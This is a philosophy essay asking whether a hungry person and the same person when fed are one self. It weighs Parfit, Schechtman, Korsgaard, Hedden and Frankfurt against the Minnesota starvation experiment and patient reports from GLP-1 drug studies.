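People who think Anna goes with her memories usually hold a psychological view of identity. Derek Parfit gives the best-known version in *Reasons and Persons* (1984). At five o'clock, Anna remembers her lunch, still means to phone her sister tonight and still believes chocolate is bad for her teeth. Parfit counts each of these as a direct connection between Anna at two and Anna at five.

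He calls a person *strongly connected* to someone a day earlier if they have at least half as many direct connections as nearly every actual person has from one day to the next. *Psychological continuity* consists of overlapping chains of strong connectedness, so Anna can be continuous with a four-year-old whose days she has almost entirely forgotten. On the psychological view, they are the same person if this continuity has the right kind of cause and nobody else is continuous with that child in the same way.

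Parfit gives no method for counting connections, so the figures here are only illustrative. Suppose 10,000 connections normally hold over a day, which puts the threshold at 5,000, and hunger alters 20 of Anna's wants. For example, chocolate appeals to her more and a half-past-five meeting less. That leaves 9,980 connections, and she would have to lose almost 5,000 more before the chain broke.

An ordinary hungry afternoon is even less likely to fall below Parfit's threshold than this suggests, because he sets the threshold at half the number of connections found in ordinary lives. Nearly everyone gets hungry and eats again every day, so that number already allows for the wants that come and go with meals.

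Mitrouchev and Buonomo object that the word "psychological" covers too much. It includes preferences, and they think anyone who holds this view has to explain how inconsistent preferences can be continuous. But Parfit's theory requires overlap, not consistency. Anna's habit of preferring apples when fed and chocolate when hungry may have lasted for years, and if so, it is another connection between her past and present.

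Parfit also thought that these psychological relations are what matters in survival, and that connectedness comes in degrees. That might give a young woman some reason to care less about herself at 80, when few of her present memories and aims will remain, but it gives Anna almost no reason to care less about herself at five o'clock. If her concern fell in proportion to the count, it would fall by 0.2%.

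### Telling a story and having to act

In *The Constitution of Selves* (1996), Marya Schechtman focuses more on which experiences and actions properly belong to a person than on numerical identity. On her narrative view, they belong to Anna if they fit into the story Anna tells of her own life. A hungry afternoon fits easily, since Anna can say that she had an early lunch, got hungry and ate the chocolate she had meant to leave. She can even include "I wasn't myself" in the story, and the "I" who says this is still the one who ate the chocolate.

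Shoemaker objects that people can be psychologically unified without telling themselves any story, and that the story might be wrong. Loewenstein's patient, for example, denied being hungry both before and after she grabbed at her lunch. Her account left out the most obvious reason for what she did, but she was still the person who did it.

Mitrouchev and Buonomo also question who tells the story. A narrator who can gather all of Anna's conflicting wants into one intelligible story looks rather like a rational planner inside her who knows what she truly wants. Economists who favour the narrative view often reject the idea that people have such a planner.

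Christine Korsgaard gave a more practical answer to Parfit in 1989. Anna has only one body, so at five o'clock she will either eat the chocolate or leave it. If her wants conflict, she has to settle the conflict and act as one agent, even when hunger gives her more conflicts to settle. Most things worth doing also take time. To train for a race, or even to cook dinner, she has to rely on herself to carry on later and treat her earlier decisions as her own.

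Having to act as one person doesn't guarantee being one. Two people in a three-legged race have to move together, but they are still two people. Korsgaard could reply that the runners can untie the rope, whereas fed Anna and hungry Anna share one body and can't separate. Even so, her argument gives Anna a better reason to treat herself as one agent than to believe she was one individual all along.

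### The case for two Annas

Some writers have described a person as having more than one self. The economist Thomas Schelling wrote of people who behave as if they were two, one who wants a lean body and another who wants dessert. The psychologist Daniel Kahneman described a person's history as "a succession of separate selves, which may have incompatible preferences". He had noticed that patients judged a painful experience differently during it and afterwards.

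Parfit imagines a young nineteenth-century Russian nobleman who will one day inherit large estates. He is a socialist and plans to give the land to the peasants, but he fears he will lose his ideals as he gets older. He signs a document that will give the land away and that only his wife can revoke, and he makes her promise never to revoke it, even if he asks. He tells her that if he loses his ideals, she should think of him as having ceased to exist.

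Anna's request to Ben has the same form as the nobleman's. Each wants their present concerns to survive a later change of mind, and asks a friend or spouse to ignore what their later self wants. But Anna only expects to want a biscuit for a couple of hours, whereas the nobleman expects to lose convictions he regards as essential to him, perhaps for good.

Parfit spoke of earlier and later selves to mark a large drop in psychological connectedness, such as the loss of ideals or a change in how someone lives. Since connectedness comes in degrees, he let speakers decide where one self ends and the next begins. Speaking this way therefore describes a life without counting the individuals in it.

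Anyone who takes "fed Anna" and "hungry Anna" literally must also explain how to count these selves. If selves differ by their state of hunger, the self who enjoyed lunch disappears during the afternoon and comes back after dinner. If they differ by time, as in the models Mitrouchev and Buonomo discuss, Anna just after lunch and Anna just after dinner are different selves. But then Anna has a new self at every moment whether or not she eats, and hunger plays no special role.

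Weather also changes people's choices. Krügel and Uhl review studies in which the weather on the day of purchase affected whether people bought convertibles. Customers who ordered winter clothing on colder days were also more likely to return it. If every such change produced a new self, a car buyer would be a different person for each combination of hunger and weather. It is simpler to say that one person wanted different things in different conditions.

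Krügel and Uhl contrast an "Aristotelian" view, on which each person has one true set of aims, with a "Heraclitean" view, on which a person may consist of several selves. But their case against favouring one of a person's conflicting preferences doesn't require several selves, because a single self can have conflicting wants, none of which automatically outranks the others.

Economists can usefully model a person as several "selves" to describe a conflict between plans and later choices, just as a model with several agents can describe a person who won't swap one pizza for another. But if the selves were literally different people, hungry Anna would be stealing when she ate the chocolate that fed Anna had bought, and fed Anna would later remember committing the theft herself.

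### Judging one moment at a time

Theories of rationality offer a more careful way to divide a person. Brian Hedden, in *Reasons without Persons* (2015), and Sarah Moss, in work published the same year, argue that what a person can rationally think or do at a given moment depends on her mental state at that moment. So at five o'clock, Anna should act on what she believes and wants then. Her after-lunch decision not to eat chocolate doesn't bind her. It may be evidence that there was a good reason to avoid chocolate, but no stronger evidence than the same decision by a sensible friend.

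Hedden argues that rationality doesn't depend on personal identity, and supports this with cases in which identity is unclear. Suppose a machine destroys Anna and builds two exact copies of her. Philosophers disagree about whether either copy is Anna. But we can work out what the copies should believe about the weather, for example, without settling this, since each can go by the memories and evidence it has. If rationality depended on identity, we would first have to settle whether either copy is Anna.

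If fed Anna pays to swap her chocolate for an apple and hungry Anna pays to swap it back, she ends up poorer with the same chocolate. A drawback of looking only at single moments is that there is no basis for calling the pair of payments irrational. Hedden accepts results of this kind. Two people who each act sensibly can also end up worse off together, and he doesn't think that this makes either of them irrational.

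Korsgaard would presumably object to this comparison because Anna, unlike two strangers, has to live with both decisions. But even if Hedden and Moss are right, it doesn't follow that Anna is more than one person. We can look for the best move in a chess position without knowing how the game got there, and the position still belongs to a single game. Similarly, we can judge what Anna does at five without relying on the fact that she was also there at two.

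### Are hungry wants less one's own?

Even if Anna is the same person when she wants the apple and when she later wants the chocolate, she may feel that only one of these desires is really hers. Harry Frankfurt's essay "Freedom of the Will and the Concept of a Person" (1971) offers a way to understand this feeling. People have desires about things, such as chocolate, and also about their own desires. A drug addict may hate his craving and want it not to move him to act. If it does anyway, Frankfurt thinks he can meaningfully say that the force that moved him was not his own. If another addict has the same craving and is happy to act on it, the force that moves him is his own.

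Applied to Anna at five o'clock, when she wants the chocolate and eats it, the test gives these results:

| Anna's attitude to her wish for chocolate | Is the wish her own? |
|---|---|
| She is content for it to move her | Yes |
| She would rather it didn't move her | No, or not fully |
| She doesn't care which of her wants moves her | She neither accepts nor disowns it |

Anna's wish for chocolate is hers if she is content to act on it, even though ghrelin and an emptying gut may have produced it. This fits Matthen's idea that hunger is an underived desire, one not reached by reasoning. People gladly accept many other such wants as their own, such as wanting company or sleep.

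In an influential 1975 objection, Gary Watson argued that a desire about a desire is still just another desire, so it is unclear why it should represent Anna any more than her wish for chocolate does. If it needs the backing of a further desire, that desire needs backing too, and so on. Frankfurt later answered that a person can end the series by committing herself wholeheartedly to one side, or by being satisfied, with no wish to change how she is.

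Frankfurt's test can give different answers as a person's hunger changes. At two o'clock, after lunch, Anna may wholeheartedly disown her afternoon wish for chocolate. At five, when she is hungry again, she may accept it just as wholeheartedly and think that she was being prim. The test gives no way to decide which answer to believe.

Satiety, like hunger, is a bodily state with its own hormones, so Anna's calmness when fed is not enough reason to trust the answer she gives then. A full stomach can make food seem less important than it will be in a few hours. If chemical causes make a hungry want less authentic, they should do the same to a fed person's lack of interest in food. A person's resistance to a hungry want is more convincing if she still feels it while she is hungry.

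### Six months of hunger

A missed lunch is an easy test for the theories so far because it changes a person so little. Starvation is a much harder one. Near the end of the Second World War, Ancel Keys and his team at the University of Minnesota semi-starved 36 healthy young men, conscientious objectors who had volunteered so that doctors could learn how to help starving civilians.

*Experimental Starvation in Man* (Keys, Brozek and colleagues, 1945) reports that the men first spent three months on a normal diet. The researchers then cut their food by about 1,400 calories a day for six months. One man left because of an illness and another for psychological reasons. The 34 who finished had lost an average of 24% of their body weight, and their tissue other than fat, bone, blood and the fluid between cells had apparently shrunk by 41%. The diet had depleted the men's energy stores (Rogers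 and Brunstrom's "bathtub") as well as the food in their guts (the "saucepan").

The men's interests narrowed. They thought constantly about food, and their favourite topics were food, farming and rural life. They lost interest in sex early. They found company "too much trouble", and each man tended to talk about his own weight and symptoms. Many said they felt old. They had been doing about 25 hours of study and 15 hours of household or laboratory work a week, but towards the end they did much of this work carelessly or not at all.

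Their moods changed as well. Small incidents annoyed them out of all proportion, and some felt violent urges, though they didn't act on them. On a standard personality questionnaire, their scores for depression, hysteria and worry about health rose, in many cases to the levels of psychiatric patients. *Does Hunger Contribute to Socioeconomic Gradients in Behavior?* describes less restraint, reporting that men went on impulsive spending sprees and sometimes took risks that endangered them.

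The men believed their minds were failing too, but tests of memory, reasoning and verbal fluency showed no appreciable decline. Keys and colleagues concluded that the men could still think as well as before but had lost much of their will to do so, except when someone was testing them.

Hunger probably caused most of these changes, although the experiment had no control group living under the same rules on full rations. The men lived in the laboratory and couldn't leave the building alone, which could make anyone irritable and self-absorbed. Keys and colleagues reply that earlier volunteers had lived there for long periods and withdrew far less. The researchers picked emotionally stable men with a strong interest in relief work, so other people might have changed more.

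On Olson's view, the men clearly survived, because the same organisms went on living even as they lost much of their tissue. The psychological view can reach the same conclusion. Suppose a man kept 99.5% of his direct psychological connections from each day to the next. That is far above Parfit's threshold, so the chain never breaks. But if the losses built up over 168 days, only about 43% of the original connections would remain. The starving man would be psychologically continuous with the man who arrived, and therefore the same person, but he would no longer be strongly connected to him.

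That figure is invented, and the real losses may have been much smaller. The men kept their memories, abilities and apparently their convictions, and some of the interests they seemed to lose may only have been dormant. Parfit's count depends on whether a dormant interest still counts as a connection if it will return with regular meals. If it does, starvation broke fewer connections than the men's behaviour suggested.

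The men kept Korsgaard's kind of unity better than they kept their interests. They had promised to see the experiment through, and most did, though they were hungry every day. Hunger made the plan harder to carry out, but it was still their own plan. Some dreamed vividly of breaking the diet and felt great remorse in the dreams.

The most useful detail for Frankfurt's theory is that some men rebelled against their own obsession with food. They resented giving in to what the report calls an "animal instinct", and a few became almost violently irritated when others talked longingly about meals. Because they disowned their craving while they were starving, we can't dismiss their attitude as a bias of people who are well fed. But not all the men felt this way, so even severe hunger doesn't determine whether a person will accept or disown the wants it brings.

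*Might Starvation-Induced Adaptations in Muscle Mass, Muscle Morphology and Muscle Function Contribute* reports that the personality scores returned to normal once the men ate properly and regained weight. But when researchers interviewed 19 of them 57 years later, the men recalled trouble with their eating and weight that had lasted between six months and five years, the Minnesota Daily reported. A change that outlasts the hunger by years looks more like a limited change of character than a passing state.

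*They starved so that others be better fed* (2005) describes interviews with the 18 men still alive in 2003 and 2004. All of them said they would do it again. The narrative view explains this well, since they had made six months of misery part of a life they were proud of. The interviews aren't good evidence of how the men felt at the time, because people revise their stories over 60 years. But none of them seems to have thought of his starving self as a different person.

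### When the hunger goes quiet

New drugs allow something like the opposite of a hunger experiment. Semaglutide (sold as Ozempic and Wegovy) and liraglutide reduce appetite by imitating the gut hormone GLP-1. Many people who take them say they lose their "food noise", meaning intrusive and persistent thoughts about eating.

*Quieting the Food Noise* (Handler, 2026) describes Stanford researchers' interviews with 30 people who had used GLP-1 drugs, including seven who had stopped taking them. One person said of life before treatment, "My whole world was around food," and added that boredom, sadness and upset had all led to eating. According to *Stigma, cost, support shape how patients live with GLP-1s* (epocrates, 2026), patients described the quieting of their thoughts about food as regaining control, not simply as a smaller appetite.

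In *Patient experiences with liraglutide for obesity and binge eating disorder* (2025), one patient described suddenly having "a lot of space in my head", and another called the effect "food peace". In *Semaglutide treatment in hypothalamic obesity* (2025), a study of people whose obesity comes from damage to the hypothalamus, a patient said they had never felt full before. Such people often sound like Frankfurt's unwilling addict after the craving has gone, because they had wanted to want food less and now they do.

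In a survey, *retrospective assessment of food noise changes after initiation* (2026), 47% to 63% of participants, depending on the statement, agreed that they had had food noise before semaglutide, compared with 15% to 20% afterwards. But they answered both sets of questions after starting the drug. Most were pleased with the treatment, which may have led them to remember their earlier food noise as worse than it was.

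Du, Yang and Chen (2026), in *Altered eating experience during GLP-1 receptor agonist therapy*, argue that food becomes less tempting on GLP-1 drugs mainly because its value to the person changes with her bodily state. They find no consistent loss of basic taste. Anna goes through the same kind of change between five o'clock and the end of dinner, but on the drugs it can last for months. It need not be permanent, though. *Changes in Eating Behaviour During Treatment With Obesity Medications* (2025) reports that all 16 people early in treatment had little or no hunger, but that hunger had begun to return among the 15 who had been treated for longer, 17 months on average.

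Users who speak of becoming "normal" aren't always talking about hunger, so the word may not mean that the drug has uncovered who they really were. In *Beyond the prescription* (2025), an American user who says "I feel normal" is describing no longer standing out after losing weight. Strangers treat thinner people differently, and that alone could change how someone sees herself.

*Food unease* (2026), a philosophy paper, questions the "food noise" story. It uses Hilde Lindemann Nelson's idea of a *master narrative*, a story shared across a culture that people use to make sense of their lives. When such a story treats fat people's hunger as an illness, the paper argues, they may come to experience ordinary hunger as something wrong with them. If so, a person can disown a want partly because others have taught her to be ashamed of it. Frankfurt's test doesn't account for this, since it depends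 only on whether she disowns the want, not on how she came to disown it.

The relief that patients described in these studies was real. Many had struggled with food for years, and some had an eating disorder or a damaged hypothalamus, so they had better reasons than shame to want the food noise to stop. But their reports don't establish that hunger in general is alien to people. Others worry that the drug, rather than the hunger, is inauthentic. In *Considering Glucagon-like Peptide-1 Receptor Agonists (GLP-1RAs) for Weight Loss* (2026), a man considering treatment hoped that most people wouldn't see it as cheating.

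Almost nobody has studied how people without obesity respond to the new obesity drugs. *The Uncharted Territory of the New Obesity Drugs in Users Without Obesity* (2025) lists as an open question whether they find the loss of hunger liberating, alienating or distressing. Someone like Anna, who enjoys looking forward to dinner, might miss being hungry.

People who have stopped taking the drugs could tell us more about ownership than people who are still on them. The patient who spoke of food peace also said that a strong craving came back when the liraglutide stopped. Researchers could ask people before, during and after treatment whether they would rather not have the wish to eat. Those who disown it only while the drug suppresses it are, like fed Anna, judging a want they don't currently feel. We have better reason to believe people who still disown it once it has fully returned.
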